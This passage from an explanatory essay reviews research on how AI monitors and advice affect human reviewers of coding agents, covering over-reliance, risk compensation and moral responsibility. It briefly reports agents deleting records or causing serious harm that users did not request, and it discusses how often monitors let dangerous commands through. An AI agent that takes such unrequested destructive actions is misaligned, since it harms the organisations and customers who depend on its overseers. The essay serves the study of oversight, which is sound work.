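The study compared ten groups of about 72 people each. One group worked unaided, and the other nine saw different parts of the AI's output. "Confidence" here means the AI's stated chance of being right. The table shows how each kind of help changed accuracy on the 280 sentences, compared with working unaided.

| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
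|---|---|---|
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | Better | No clear change |
| Evidence and reasoning, with or without confidence | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict only | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Verdict, evidence and reasoning, with or without confidence | Better | Worse |
| Two opposing cases, as in a debate | No clear change | No clear change |

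Only the search results with selected quotations, which the researchers call evidence-only help, significantly raised overall accuracy, from 67.3% to 73.3% (one caption in the paper gives the starting figure as 69.3%). People with this help were right on 79.3% of the sentences that the AI had judged correctly, compared with 71.3% for the unaided group. On the sentences that the AI had misjudged, the two groups did about equally well (64.0% with this help and 61.5% unaided).

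Raters who saw the AI's verdict with its evidence and reasoning were even more accurate when the AI was right, at 86%. But their overall accuracy was only 69.8%, which implies that they were right on roughly 45% of the sentences the AI had misjudged. The explanations made people easier to persuade whether or not the AI was right. An experiment by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, described in *AI Consilium* (2026), had a similar result. Systematically biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

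A bare verdict caused no significant over-reliance, but this does not show that bare verdicts are safe. Among the kinds of help that caused no significant over-reliance, the largest estimated loss was −0.343 on the log-odds scale, which just missed the threshold for significance. Showing the verdict with its confidence led to a nearly identical loss of −0.356, which just reached the threshold.

In the debate format, one copy of the model argued that the sentence was accurate and another argued that it wasn't, which is close to what Google DeepMind's safety researchers have proposed. The debate neither helped people nor misled them. They may have ignored it because it was twice as long as any other format. Also, nobody had trained the model to argue both sides.

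All the assisted groups received repeated warnings that the AI could be wrong. Such warnings seem to have some effect. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants who had been warned later reported noticing errors in the AI's results, compared with 81.6% of those who hadn't. But it is easier to know that an AI makes mistakes than to tell which of its answers are wrong.

Evidence-only help may work because people have to reach a verdict themselves. It may also work just because hiding the AI's verdict removes the faulty part of its answer. Jain and colleagues counted the AI as wrong whenever its verdict was wrong, even if it had found good quotations and drawn the wrong conclusion from them.

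Evidence-only help for Ines might be a note that the directory contains transaction records, shown with the relevant page of the company's retention policy but no "safe" or "unsafe" label. She would make the decision entirely herself, which may also affect how responsible she feels for it.

Finally, Jain and colleagues gave evidence-only help to a larger group of 264 people to get several answers per sentence. The majority answer was right on 84.5% of the 280 difficult sentences. Combining these majority answers with the AI's answers on the rest raised overall accuracy to 91.3%, the best result in the study. Practice may explain part of the improvement, because people from the earlier experiments could take part again.

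### When raters gained practice

In a later round, with about 471 people per group, the pool of raters was much better at the task. Unaided individuals were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1%, and on 74.1% of the 280 difficult ones.

Showing people only the evidence no longer made a significant difference. Showing them everything, including the verdict and confidence, now lowered accuracy on the difficult sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Sending those sentences to people still improved overall accuracy, to 90.3% when they worked unaided and 90.5% when they saw the evidence.

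The formula above may explain why help can turn harmful even when people trust the AI no more than before. As people improve, the AI has fewer chances to correct them (g shrinks) and more chances to mislead them (h grows). The same willingness to follow the AI then does more harm than good. The researchers did not track individuals from round to round, so weaker raters may also have dropped out, but the arithmetic would be the same.

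A company that tries out a review tool on new staff may get misleading results, because the tool might help them but harm an experienced reviewer like Ines. After a few months, it might harm the new staff too. Jain and colleagues call the best division of work between people and AI a "moving target".

The result also depends on the task and the AI. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with the same senior researcher, tested routing uncertain cases to people on eight sets of questions, including difficult science problems and attempts to detect deception. Accuracy rose from 68.9% for the AI alone to 69.3%. The AI was wrong where people were right on just 8.9% of items, and its confidence was a poor predictor of which items those were. On the deception tasks, which matter most for safety, its confidence was no better than chance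 at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

Xu and colleagues also showed people the AI's two most likely answers on items where it was unsure. This raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points where the AI was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. They interpret the difference as over-reliance, but it doesn't meet Jain and colleagues' stricter definition, because people did no worse than they had unaided. The participants were members of the public, and Xu and colleagues note that the results could be very different with experts, particularly on questions that need specialist knowledge.

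### Experts who miss an AI's errors

Expertise offers only partial protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with an AI's suggestions. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating in 79.7% of cases when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

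A clinic would soon stop using an AI that is wrong in 30% of cases, and the radiologists did not have months to learn which of its suggestions to doubt. Still, when the AI's suggestion was wrong, more than half of the experienced readers' ratings were also wrong, even though specialists read such images as part of their job.

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested whether teachers miss an AI's errors because they place special trust in machines. The researchers showed 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work with a mark of 5 out of 10 and varied only whether they said a colleague or an AI had given it. Each answer was labelled correct or incorrect, so teachers could work out the fair mark by counting. The fair mark was 8 for some teachers, which made the 5 too harsh, and 2 for others, which made it too lenient.

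Goulas and colleagues found that when teachers saw a mark that was too harsh, their own marks ended up 1.38 points from the fair mark if they thought a colleague had given it and 1.58 points away if they thought an AI had. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, they estimated that the AI label widened this gap by 0.30 points, or 22%. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference. Teachers seem to have taken harshness as a sign that an AI was competent. According to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology were the least likely to correct a harsh AI mark.

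Most of the error was there even without the AI label, though. Teachers who thought they were checking a colleague still missed the fair mark by well over a point, on a task that required only counting to five. *Source-Dependent Deference* also describes an earlier experiment by Susanne Gaube and colleagues, which gave people medical advice written by humans but sometimes labelled as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made them less accurate whichever label it had. So a monitor's verdict may sway Ines mainly because she sees a verdict before she has formed her own. A second human reviewer who gave an opinion first would cause much of the same trouble.

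Good evidence doesn't always keep experts from wrongly relying on AI, either. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology answered questions, saw an AI's answers with the sources it cited, and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but gave up 23 right ones.

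In 48 cases, the physician was initially right and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept the right answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the AI's citations supported its answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and a physician who was already wavering might have been more inclined to see support in a citation. The AI's answer was also on the screen, so this was not evidence-only help. But the result suggests that evidence-only help is limited because real quotations can make a wrong conclusion look right.

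### People who rely on the AI too little

People often give AI advice too little weight, and in some studies this is more common than giving it too much. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, because the radiologists gave them too little weight. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction and their own reading as independent evidence when the two overlapped. The researchers concluded that, unless radiologists can unlearn these habits, a hospital should usually give a case to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, rather than to a radiologist with the AI's help.

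*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports more encouraging results from legal review. Reviewers relied on some of the AI's wrong recommendations but caught most of them, and its advice helped them on balance.

In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with AI help. They ignored good advice in 3.9% of the cases where it could have helped them, and bad advice misled them in only 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. But when more than one AI gave the same wrong answer, they gave up a right answer over 10% of the time. Ines is in a similar position when an agent proposes an action and a monitor approves it. She may count this as two opinions in favour, but if both systems run on similar models, they could easily miss the same problem.

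### Over-reliance, effort and motivation

These experiments measure accuracy and reliance, but none measures safety motivation. The data on effort don't fit well with the assumption that people who over-rely on an AI are being lazy and therefore don't care.

In the Google DeepMind study, every kind of help made people spend longer on each sentence, even the kinds that caused over-reliance. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found the reverse in a fact-checking experiment with 1,501 people. Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain about it than when it was completely unsure, much as recruiters in another experiment tried less when they had a better AI. Yet they relied on the AI too little. Whenever it was fairly confident, they would have been right more often if they had copied its answer. The researchers attributed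 this mostly to participants' overconfidence in what they had found out for themselves.

So people can rely on the AI too much even when they make more effort, and too little when they make less. Over-reliance looks more like a mistake about whom to believe than a lack of effort. If so, Ines could defer to the monitor because she wants the safest outcome and thinks the monitor knows better.

Jain and colleagues also came close to testing motivation by offering some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their ratings right. The raters slowed down, but the bonus didn't significantly raise overall accuracy, either with or without the AI's help. Those who saw the AI's verdict and reasoning still did significantly worse than unaided raters on the sentences the AI had misjudged.

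This suggests that over-reliance isn't only due to lack of effort. The evidence isn't decisive, because average accuracy on these sentences was below 80% in every group, and many raters may have thought they couldn't earn the bonus. Earlier research also found that paying more for accuracy reduces over-reliance. Money is a poor proxy for caring about safety, because a bonus gives people a reason to get this sentence right but no reason to report a problem that nobody asked about.

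The participants had little safety motivation to lose, since most had no connection to the organisation whose work they checked and they stayed for only an hour or two. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) similarly criticises controlled studies of oversight for mostly using artificial checking tasks and indirect measures. The experiments show that a reviewer's judgement can get worse beside an AI, which supports premise 2 if judgement counts along with attention and effort. They provide no evidence on whether the reviewer would care less about other hazards, as premise 3 requires.

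### Asking for the person's judgement first

If verdicts sway people because they come first, a company could ask for the person's own judgement before showing the AI's. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and similar measures in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) and found that the measures reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did. However, people disliked the designs that worked best. People who enjoy hard thinking also benefited more than others, which is one of the few signs in this research that a kind of motivation matters, though enjoying mental effort is different from caring about safety.

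Later tests with experts are less encouraging. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 physicians to consult an AI either before or after making their own diagnosis. Those who saw the AI first scored 85% and those who judged first scored 82%, not a significant difference. Both groups did better than physicians with conventional resources, who scored 75%. Physicians who saw the AI first did significantly better, by 8.9 points, on the final diagnosis and the next steps for the patient.

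That result is weak evidence about over-reliance because the AI alone scored at least as well as either group (the paper gives its score as both 87% and 90%). When an AI is that accurate, physicians risk few extra mistakes by taking its advice from the start. Forming their own judgment first should help most when the AI is wrong, but the trial didn't include planted errors that would have tested this.

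Committing to an answer first doesn't make people stick to it, either. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists made their own estimate, saw the AI's and then gave a final one. On average, they moved about halfway towards the AI's estimate. This could be sensible, since the average of two estimates is often more accurate than either one if their errors differ. But Ines has to either approve a deletion or reject it, so she can't compromise in the same way. The physicians who gave up correct answers because the AI's citations looked convincing had also written down their own answers first.

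Judging first still has a practical advantage. Ines would have to read the request before she saw the monitor's assessment, and if she then changed her mind, the company would have a record of her original objection. When she and the monitor disagreed, a colleague could review the case so that she didn't simply give way in private.

The company would also have to keep Ines's verdict from the monitor. Everett and colleagues instructed their AI to analyse each case independently before it considered the physician's answer, but its analysis still seemed to follow what the physician had written. If a monitor did the same with Ines's verdict, she would take its agreement as confirmation even though it largely repeated her own opinion.

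## Risk compensation

Ines might also keep checking as carefully as before but let agents do riskier work. Before her company had a monitor, she let agents work only on a copy of the payments database, and she stayed at her desk while they ran. Now she lets one change the live database overnight and reads its log line by line the next morning.

Risk compensation means behaving less cautiously because one feels protected. People who compensate take on riskier work, whereas complacent people do the same work but check a reliable machine less. A company could therefore have more accidents even if its reviewers are as attentive as before, because its agents are doing more dangerous things.

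### Peltzman and Wilde

The economist Sam Peltzman made the idea famous with a 1975 study of American car safety rules. From the 1960s, the rules required seat belts, padded instrument panels and steering columns that absorb energy in a crash. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been about 20% higher without such devices. Peltzman used accident data from 1947 to 1972 to estimate how many people would have died without the rules. He concluded that the rules had saved some car occupants but had not lowered the overall death rate, because more pedestrians died.

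Vrolix (2006) explains the reasoning behind this "Peltzman effect" in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, a review of the research. Drivers want to be safe, but they also want to arrive early or enjoy themselves, so they accept some danger in exchange for speed. A seat belt makes driving fast less dangerous for them, so they drive faster. The theory doesn't predict how much faster. Drivers may still end up safer than before, but pedestrians are in more danger because the cars are faster and seat belts don't protect them.

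Other researchers soon disputed Peltzman's result. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) cited several studies in which seat belts and the federal design standards had substantially reduced deaths among car occupants. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some compensation, but the benefit of the safety devices far outweighed it.

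The psychologist Gerald Wilde made a stronger claim, which he called risk homeostasis. In the ILO Encyclopaedia's *Accident Models* (2011), he argued that people have a target level of risk and adjust their behaviour until the risk they perceive matches it, taking more risks when life feels safer and fewer when it feels more dangerous. His favourite example was Sweden's switch from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967. Serious accidents fell sharply while people found the roads alarming, then returned to their earlier level within about a year.

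On Wilde's theory, a safety device may lower accidents per kilometre, but only a change in people's target level of risk can lower accidents per person for long. However, Wilde gave no way to measure the target separately, so if accidents fall and stay down after a new law, a defender of the theory can always say that the law must have lowered the target.

In both theories, protected people still care about safety. Peltzman's driver values her life as much as before but gives up some of her added safety to drive faster. Wilde's driver keeps the same target level of risk, whereas a loss of safety motivation would be more like a rise in that target. Risk compensation therefore bears mainly on premise 4, because it could cancel out the safety a monitor adds, and it gives no direct support to premise 3.

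### How large an offset can be

Suppose a team's agents would cause ten harmful incidents a year without a monitor, and a monitor stops 80% of them. The number of incidents that still occur depends on how much additional risky work the team takes on.

| Risky work | Incidents a year | Offset |
|---|---|---|
| Same as before | 2 | None |
| Twice as much | 4 | Partial (a quarter of the benefit lost) |
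| Five times as much | 10 | Full |
| Six times as much | 12 | More than full |

If a monitor catches a share m of incidents, risky work must grow by a factor of 1/(1 − m) to fully offset the monitor's benefit. The work would have to double if the monitor catches half of incidents, and grow about ninefold if it catches 89%. People would therefore have to do far more risky work to cancel out a good monitor through volume alone.

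A team could more than offset a monitor's benefit faster by changing the kind of work it does. Suppose it would have 10 incidents without a monitor. If it doubles its risky work and the new mix includes tasks the monitor understands poorly, so that the overall catch rate falls to 40%, it will have 12. A team that knew this would probably not make the change, since it would be worse off than with no monitor. People usually take on enough extra risk to outweigh a safeguard's benefit only when they overestimate how well it protects them.

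### Anti-lock brakes

Anti-lock brakes keep a car's wheels from locking, so the driver can still steer while braking hard. They work well on test tracks, but early studies of real crashes found much smaller benefits than engineers had expected.

The best-known evidence that drivers compensate for anti-lock brakes comes from Munich. Aschenbrenner and Biehl, in *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, randomly assigned taxi drivers to cars with or without anti-lock brakes. Between 1981 and 1983, the taxis with them had slightly more accidents than the others, though the difference was not statistically significant. In a study of driving style in 1985 and 1986, the drivers with anti-lock brakes went faster, took sharper turns, kept to their lanes less accurately and got into more situations where somebody had to act quickly to avoid a crash.

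If drivers fully offset the benefit of anti-lock brakes, taxis with and without them would have equal accident rates, but the rates would also be equal if the brakes prevented few taxi accidents. The change in driving style is better evidence of compensation. Vrolix describes a Norwegian study that found a similar change by filming taxis between Oslo and its airport. Taxis with anti-lock brakes followed the car in front by 2.2 seconds and those without by 2.8, a difference of about 13 metres at 80 km/h.

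The strongest evidence on the other side comes from the American road safety agency. Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2002), in *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.2*, lent instrumented cars to 12 commuters in Ohio for two months each, with the anti-lock brakes working in only one of the months. The drivers' speed, following distance, steering and overtaking did not differ significantly between the two months. Twelve people are too few to reveal a small effect, but the same measurements showed differences between younger and older drivers. In a larger roadside study by the agency, cars with anti-lock brakes went slightly faster at every site, but the differences were not significant.

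These results may not conflict. Taxi drivers are on the road all day, know their brakes well and have a financial reason to hurry. The Ohio recruits thought they were testing data-collection equipment. In a national telephone survey that Mazzae and colleagues describe, 18% of drivers didn't know whether their car had anti-lock brakes, so they couldn't have deliberately taken advantage of them.

### Seat belts, helmets and partial automation

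In 1983, Britain made seat belts compulsory in the front seats of cars. According to a study by Andrew Harvey and James Durbin that Vrolix reviews, casualties among car drivers fell by 23%, while deaths rose by 7.8% among pedestrians and 13.4% among cyclists. Harvey and Durbin thought risk compensation was possible but did not rule out other causes. William Evans and John Graham studied all 50 US states and estimated that belt laws cut deaths among car occupants by about 8%, roughly what engineers had predicted. They therefore rejected risk homeostasis, though they also found signs of more deaths among cyclists and pedestrians.

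Later work has given less support to Peltzman's argument. In 2003, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav used data on actual seat belt use in each state and allowed for the possibility that people wear belts more where roads are more dangerous. They found that belt use reduced total deaths, though by less than the government had assumed, and found no significant evidence that it made drivers more careless towards others.

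One small experiment still suggests that some drivers compensate for wearing a seat belt. Wiel Janssen had people who didn't normally wear belts put them on for a 105 km motorway drive in the Netherlands, and they drove faster. Comparisons between people who chose to wear belts and people who didn't can easily hide such an effect, because habitual wearers are likely to be more cautious already.

Human Kinetics' *Work to establish effective injury prevention measures* cites a finding that skiers and snowboarders with helmets went nearly 5 km/h faster than those without, but fast skiers have more reason to buy a helmet. To avoid this selection problem, Tim Gamble and Ian Walker (2016) asked 80 people to play a computer gambling game while wearing an eye tracker mounted on either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap. The helmet group took more risks, although the helmet gave no protection against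 losing the game. Mahsa Esmaeilikia and colleagues reviewed 23 studies of cyclists in 2019 and found that 18 gave no support to risk compensation. The only two that clearly supported it came from the same laboratory.

Partial automation is closer to an AI monitor because it takes over part of a person's task. Adaptive cruise control, for example, keeps a car at a set distance from the one in front. In a simulator study by Marika Hoedemaeker and Karel Brookhuis, people who used it drove faster and came closer to other cars. In a more recent study of 40 drivers on real roads, Samuel Monfort and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that people were 24% more likely to speed on motorways when they used it. The drivers chose when to switch it on, so some may have used it mainly when the road was clear and they meant to go fast anyway.

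Other trials of the same technology found complacency instead. In a simulator test that Vrolix describes, 4 of 12 drivers hit the car in front when the system failed, although they had not been driving faster or closer than usual. The same device can therefore lead to either risk compensation or complacency, and a crash count would not show which had occurred.

### Hedlund's four conditions

The road-safety researcher James Hedlund described risk compensation as "using up" added safety through riskier actions. He reviewed the evidence in 2000 and concluded that people are more likely to do this when they notice the protection, when it affects them (for instance by making a task easier or making them feel safer), and when they have both a motive to behave differently and enough freedom to do it.

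Developers who run coding agents often meet all four conditions, and in this respect they resemble the Munich taxi drivers more than the Ohio commuters. A developer who switches on Claude Code's auto mode knows it is on and sees when it blocks something. The permission prompts disappear, which makes the work easier. Most developers have a deadline or a long list of tasks, so they have a motive. They also choose which tasks to give the agent, what it may access and how long to leave it alone.

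Another of Vrolix's sources, Rune Elvik, argued that people compensate more for measures that prevent accidents than for measures that make accidents less harmful. Drivers feel the effect of better brakes every day, but few ever experience an airbag deploying. A monitor that blocks dangerous commands is more like the brakes, while a backup that can restore a deleted database is more like the airbag, though developers who restore files every week may come to rely on the backup too.

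The conditions apply less well to someone who only reviews. When a finished change reaches Ines, someone else has already decided its size and what the agent could access. She can compensate by accepting a bigger change or not insisting on a missing test, but she has less freedom than the developer who sent the change. The developer may therefore compensate first and make her reviews harder, which she could mistake for a decline in her own attention.

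The four arrangements also differ in how visible the monitor is. OpenAI's monitor reviews the records of agents' sessions after they end, so a developer whose work it never flags may forget about it. Auto mode is easy to notice when someone first chooses it, but new sessions on many plans now start in it by default, so some users may eventually know very little about it. This would reduce risk compensation, but those users also couldn't tell when the protection was missing.

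Companies can also limit users' freedom to take more risk when a monitor is present. In auto mode, Anthropic sets aside any standing permission broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code without a check. The monitor also refuses certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, even if the user asks for them. A developer who feels safe can still give the agent a harder task, but cannot remove these protections without leaving the mode.

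### What compensation would look like

Four changes in how developers work would be natural places to look for compensation. Each could also have a harmless explanation.

| Possible sign | How it adds risk | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Larger changes | Faults are harder to find and undo | Newer agents can finish bigger tasks |
| Wider permissions | One mistake can do more damage | Developers got tired of prompts |
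| Longer unattended runs | Nobody is there to stop a bad plan | The work needs more time |
| Weaker tests | More faults reach customers | The monitor covers the same faults |

The second row shows why a company can't measure risk compensation just by counting wide permissions after it installs a monitor. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that let the agent run some shell commands without asking, and many of these rules in effect let it run anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off entirely. These users accepted the risk with little or no protection, apparently to avoid interruptions. Any who move to auto mode are accepting less risk than before, even if their agents then run all night.

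Anthropic also promotes auto mode as a way to leave agents working for hours, and says that the robotics company Nuro runs research agents overnight. This fits Peltzman's account of risk compensation, since people are taking some of the benefit as output instead of safety. The trade can still be a good one, because an organisation that wanted no risk at all would not run coding agents.

The trade is worse when someone else bears the consequences. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) argues that systems that can easily undo an agent's mistakes encourage their designers to let it guess and fail more often. The designers get a faster product, while other people have to deal with constant reversals. Economists call this moral hazard. The paper proposes counting every reversal against the agent's record, much as airlines record near misses. It offers no measurements to support its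 argument, but it suggests that customers could be in the pedestrian's position. If Ines's overnight run corrupts payments, they lose money, although they had no say in whether the agent should run overnight.

### The 25% figure

Anthropic reports that, among organisations on its team and enterprise plans that adopted auto mode, users of the mode "ship about 25% more PRs" (pull requests, or proposed code changes to a shared program). This increase is not evidence of risk compensation, although it resembles faster driving.

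The 25% increase is in the number of changes and doesn't show what they contain. Developers might be making more changes of the same kind, or dividing the same work into smaller changes that are safer to review. If each change carries the same risk as before, 25% more changes means 25% more faults in total. To show greater risk per change, Anthropic would have to compare the changes' size, the systems they affect, their tests or how often they later cause problems.

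The figure also doesn't show that auto mode caused the increase. Anthropic doesn't say whether it compared adopters with other users or with their own earlier output. Either way, people who choose auto mode probably differ from people who don't. Wu and colleagues cite a survey of 448 Microsoft developers in which those with more AI experience and more tolerance for risk accepted more autonomy from AI. Such people may have produced more changes even without auto mode. *Let the Agent Do It?* describes another Microsoft study, in which developers merged more changes after they started using coding agents, so part of the 25% could come from heavier use of agents rather than from the monitor.

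Even if auto mode caused the whole increase, that would not by itself show risk compensation. An agent that no longer stops to wait for permission will finish more work in a day, even when its user feels no safer and takes no additional risk.

The increase is also small compared with what it would take to cancel out the monitor's benefit. In Anthropic's test, people let through about 86% of dangerous commands and the monitor let through 11%. If those rates held in ordinary work, users who switched from prompts to the monitor would have to expose themselves to nearly eight times as many dangerous commands for the same number to get through. This comparison is rough, because the number of changes is a poor measure of the number of dangerous commands and a single disaster can do more harm than many small ones.

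### Recent studies of people working with agents

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned monitors to some developers and then measured how much risk the developers take when choosing tasks and permissions. A few studies from 2026 come close.

When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses called for agents that were bounded, observable or reversible. Many developers, then, say they would give agents more autonomy if they were better protected. But their reported behavior didn't show this pattern. The survey compared the autonomy developers gave agents for particular kinds of work with their use of particular safeguards, and none of the 110 comparisons was statistically significant. If protection were an important reason for granting autonomy, the two should tend to go together. However, the survey covered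 many kinds of safeguards, and few of these developers relied on a second AI tool to review code.

In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) gave 45 frequent chatbot users a browser tool in which a second AI flagged doubtful answers. Over two weeks, nearly all reported becoming more aware of possible harms, but this did not necessarily change how they behaved. The study therefore shows no clear sign of risk compensation, though a tool that points out an AI's faults may make people feel warned rather than protected.

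Yan's experiment found weak evidence of risk compensation. People whose AI model cleared the harmless actions were slightly more likely to approve the excessive ones than people who had to decide on everything. This was true of six of the seven excessive actions, but the overall gap could be due to chance. People who had written their own rules approved 66.8% of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3% for those who decided on everything. Having rules may have made them feel that things were under control. However, their rules had already blocked some excessive actions, so the two rates can't be fairly compared.

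Choosing their own safety rules can also make people more careful. COSSA (2023), an American association for the social sciences, describes a study of delivery drivers at two stores. Drivers at one store helped set a goal of stopping completely at 80% or more of intersections, while management imposed the same goal at the other. Both groups met it, but only the drivers who had helped set it also began using their turn signals and seat belts more. Most of the rules that people wrote in Yan's experiment only told the assistant to ask each time, so they didn't commit anyone to a limit. A team that agreed on firm limits for its agents might behave more like the first group of drivers, though nobody has tested this with AI monitors.

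Anthropic's records provide some evidence that risk compensation does not fully offset the benefit of a monitor. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. If auto mode users had taken on enough extra risk to cancel out the monitor's benefit, the second figure should have been at least as high as the first. But users chose their own mode, and the figures cover only flagged sessions. They are also rates per session, so they would miss compensation in which people who feel safe run many more sessions.

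In August, Anthropic switched individual and team plans to auto mode by default but left enterprise customers to opt in. It could learn more by comparing how permissions, run lengths and tests changed in the two groups. Many of the switched users did not choose the mode, so this comparison would reduce selection bias. A company could also distinguish risk compensation from a loss of motivation by later turning the monitor off for a while. A developer who had only been compensating should become cautious again, as Swedish drivers did when the roads felt dangerous, while one who had stopped caring would keep leaving the agent alone with the live database.

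## Felt moral responsibility and moral buy-in

A developer who runs riskier jobs because a monitor protects her may still believe that any harm would be her fault. But in the third version of Ines's story, Ines approves the deletion after a colleague misinforms her, and once the transaction logs are gone, she holds whoever runs the monitor responsible, not herself.

This could mean that Ines has stopped caring about safety, or it could be a fair judgement about one bad afternoon. Premise 3 holds only if monitors change what people care about, and changing whom they blame for one incident is not enough.

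### Blame, accountability and caring

Felt moral responsibility is a person's own judgement that they would deserve blame or credit for an outcome. Formal accountability depends instead on rules. Ines's name is in the approval log, so her manager will ask her to explain the outcome whether or not she feels responsible for it. Moral buy-in means adopting the safety goal as one's own and therefore acting on it without being asked.

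Ines could blame the loss entirely on the monitor team and still spend her evening working out how to keep agents away from records the company must retain. She would have buy-in without feeling responsible for the deletion. Another reviewer might feel terrible about the same mistake for a week and never report a hazard outside his job.

### The causal and knowledge conditions

Philosophers usually set two conditions for holding someone morally responsible for harm. The person must have caused the harm or contributed to it, and they must have understood enough about the situation to see what their action might do. Philosophers call these the causal and epistemic conditions. Ignorance is a poor excuse if the person should have found out.

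Ines meets the causal condition, because the agent couldn't delete the directory without her approval. Whether she meets the knowledge condition depends on the version of the story. If she skimmed over the line, she didn't know what she was approving, but she could have read it. If she asked a colleague and got a wrong answer, she made a reasonable attempt to find out and has a much better excuse. The monitor's team contributed too, but that doesn't automatically make her less responsible, since two people can each be fully to blame for the same harm.

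The four ways of using a monitor leave a person in very different positions.

| Arrangement | Did the person contribute to the harm? | Could they have known? |
|---|---|---|
| A critic comments before the person decides | Yes, by approving | Usually, if they read the change |
| A rater chooses which items the person sees | Yes, for the items it sends them | Usually, for those items |
| A filter passes on suspicious sessions afterwards | No, the harm has already happened | Only afterwards |
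| A gate decides in the person's place | Only by switching it on or giving the agent too much access | Only in general terms |

Someone who feels less responsible after a gate takes over her approvals may be right, because she has less control and sees less.

### The moral crumple zone

Other people may blame her anyway. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how this happens after accidents with automated systems. A person who hardly controlled the system absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

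One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct gauge of the water level. The operators concluded from misleading readings that there was too much water, and they shut off the backup pumps. Managers had known for weeks about the clogging that set off the accident. Less than two weeks after the meltdown, a newspaper blamed it mainly on human error in a front-page headline.

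Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly manually, and they stalled the plane. Two of the three had spent most of their flying hours watching automated systems. Airbus already knew the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but American news coverage focused on the pilots. American regulations make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for an aircraft, no matter how much of the flying software does.

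The operators and pilots made serious mistakes, so some of the blame was fair. Elish objects that people tended to blame them and overlook the designers and managers who had put them in that position.

People sometimes blame the machine instead of the operator. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians had no way to see that the machine had malfunctioned, and months of inquiries had traced the fault before the public heard about it. Ines is in a worse position than those technicians because the request was on her screen and her name is in the log.

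Elish chose these cases to illustrate an idea, so they can't show how common moral crumple zones are. An experiment by Nyilasy and colleagues gives the idea some broader support. They asked 602 people to judge a bank employee whose two-member team had made a harmful mistake with loans. Participants rated the employee about 11 to 14 points more responsible on a 100-point scale when the teammate was an AI than when it was a person. In software, though, people may blame someone other than the reviewer. In the LeadDev survey, far more respondents would have held the person who requested an AI-written change accountable than the person who approved it.

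The term "moral crumple zone" describes whom other people blame, and the person they blame might feel guilty, wronged or both. Reviewers who expect to be blamed for things they can't control might also protect themselves, for instance by refusing anything unusual and documenting every check. That would leave them less time to look for hazards, but it would be a response to unfair accountability rather than evidence that they no longer care about safety.

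### The drone experiment

The most direct evidence on felt responsibility comes from an experiment in which an AI limited what people could choose. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, asked 274 people recruited online to oversee a simulated delivery drone. Each person watched ten 40-second flight videos. Thirty seconds into each one, an alarm warned of a problem such as strong wind, a low battery or an obstacle. When the video ended, the person had seven seconds to pick one of six actions shown on the screen, such as flying higher or landing at once.

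The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. One group could pick any of the six actions. For the others, a simulated AI greyed out the actions it classified as unsafe and left four, two or one. In the first nine flights, it always left the action that would save the drone. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that all participants would have at least one crash to judge.

People with only one option felt less responsible for that crash than people in any other group. They also felt they had done less to cause it and known less about it, which fits the causal and knowledge conditions. People with two, four or six options did not differ significantly in how responsible they felt.

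The one-option group was also the fastest and most accurate over the first nine flights. The design more or less guaranteed this, because their only option was always the right one. Having two options instead of six did not significantly improve accuracy.

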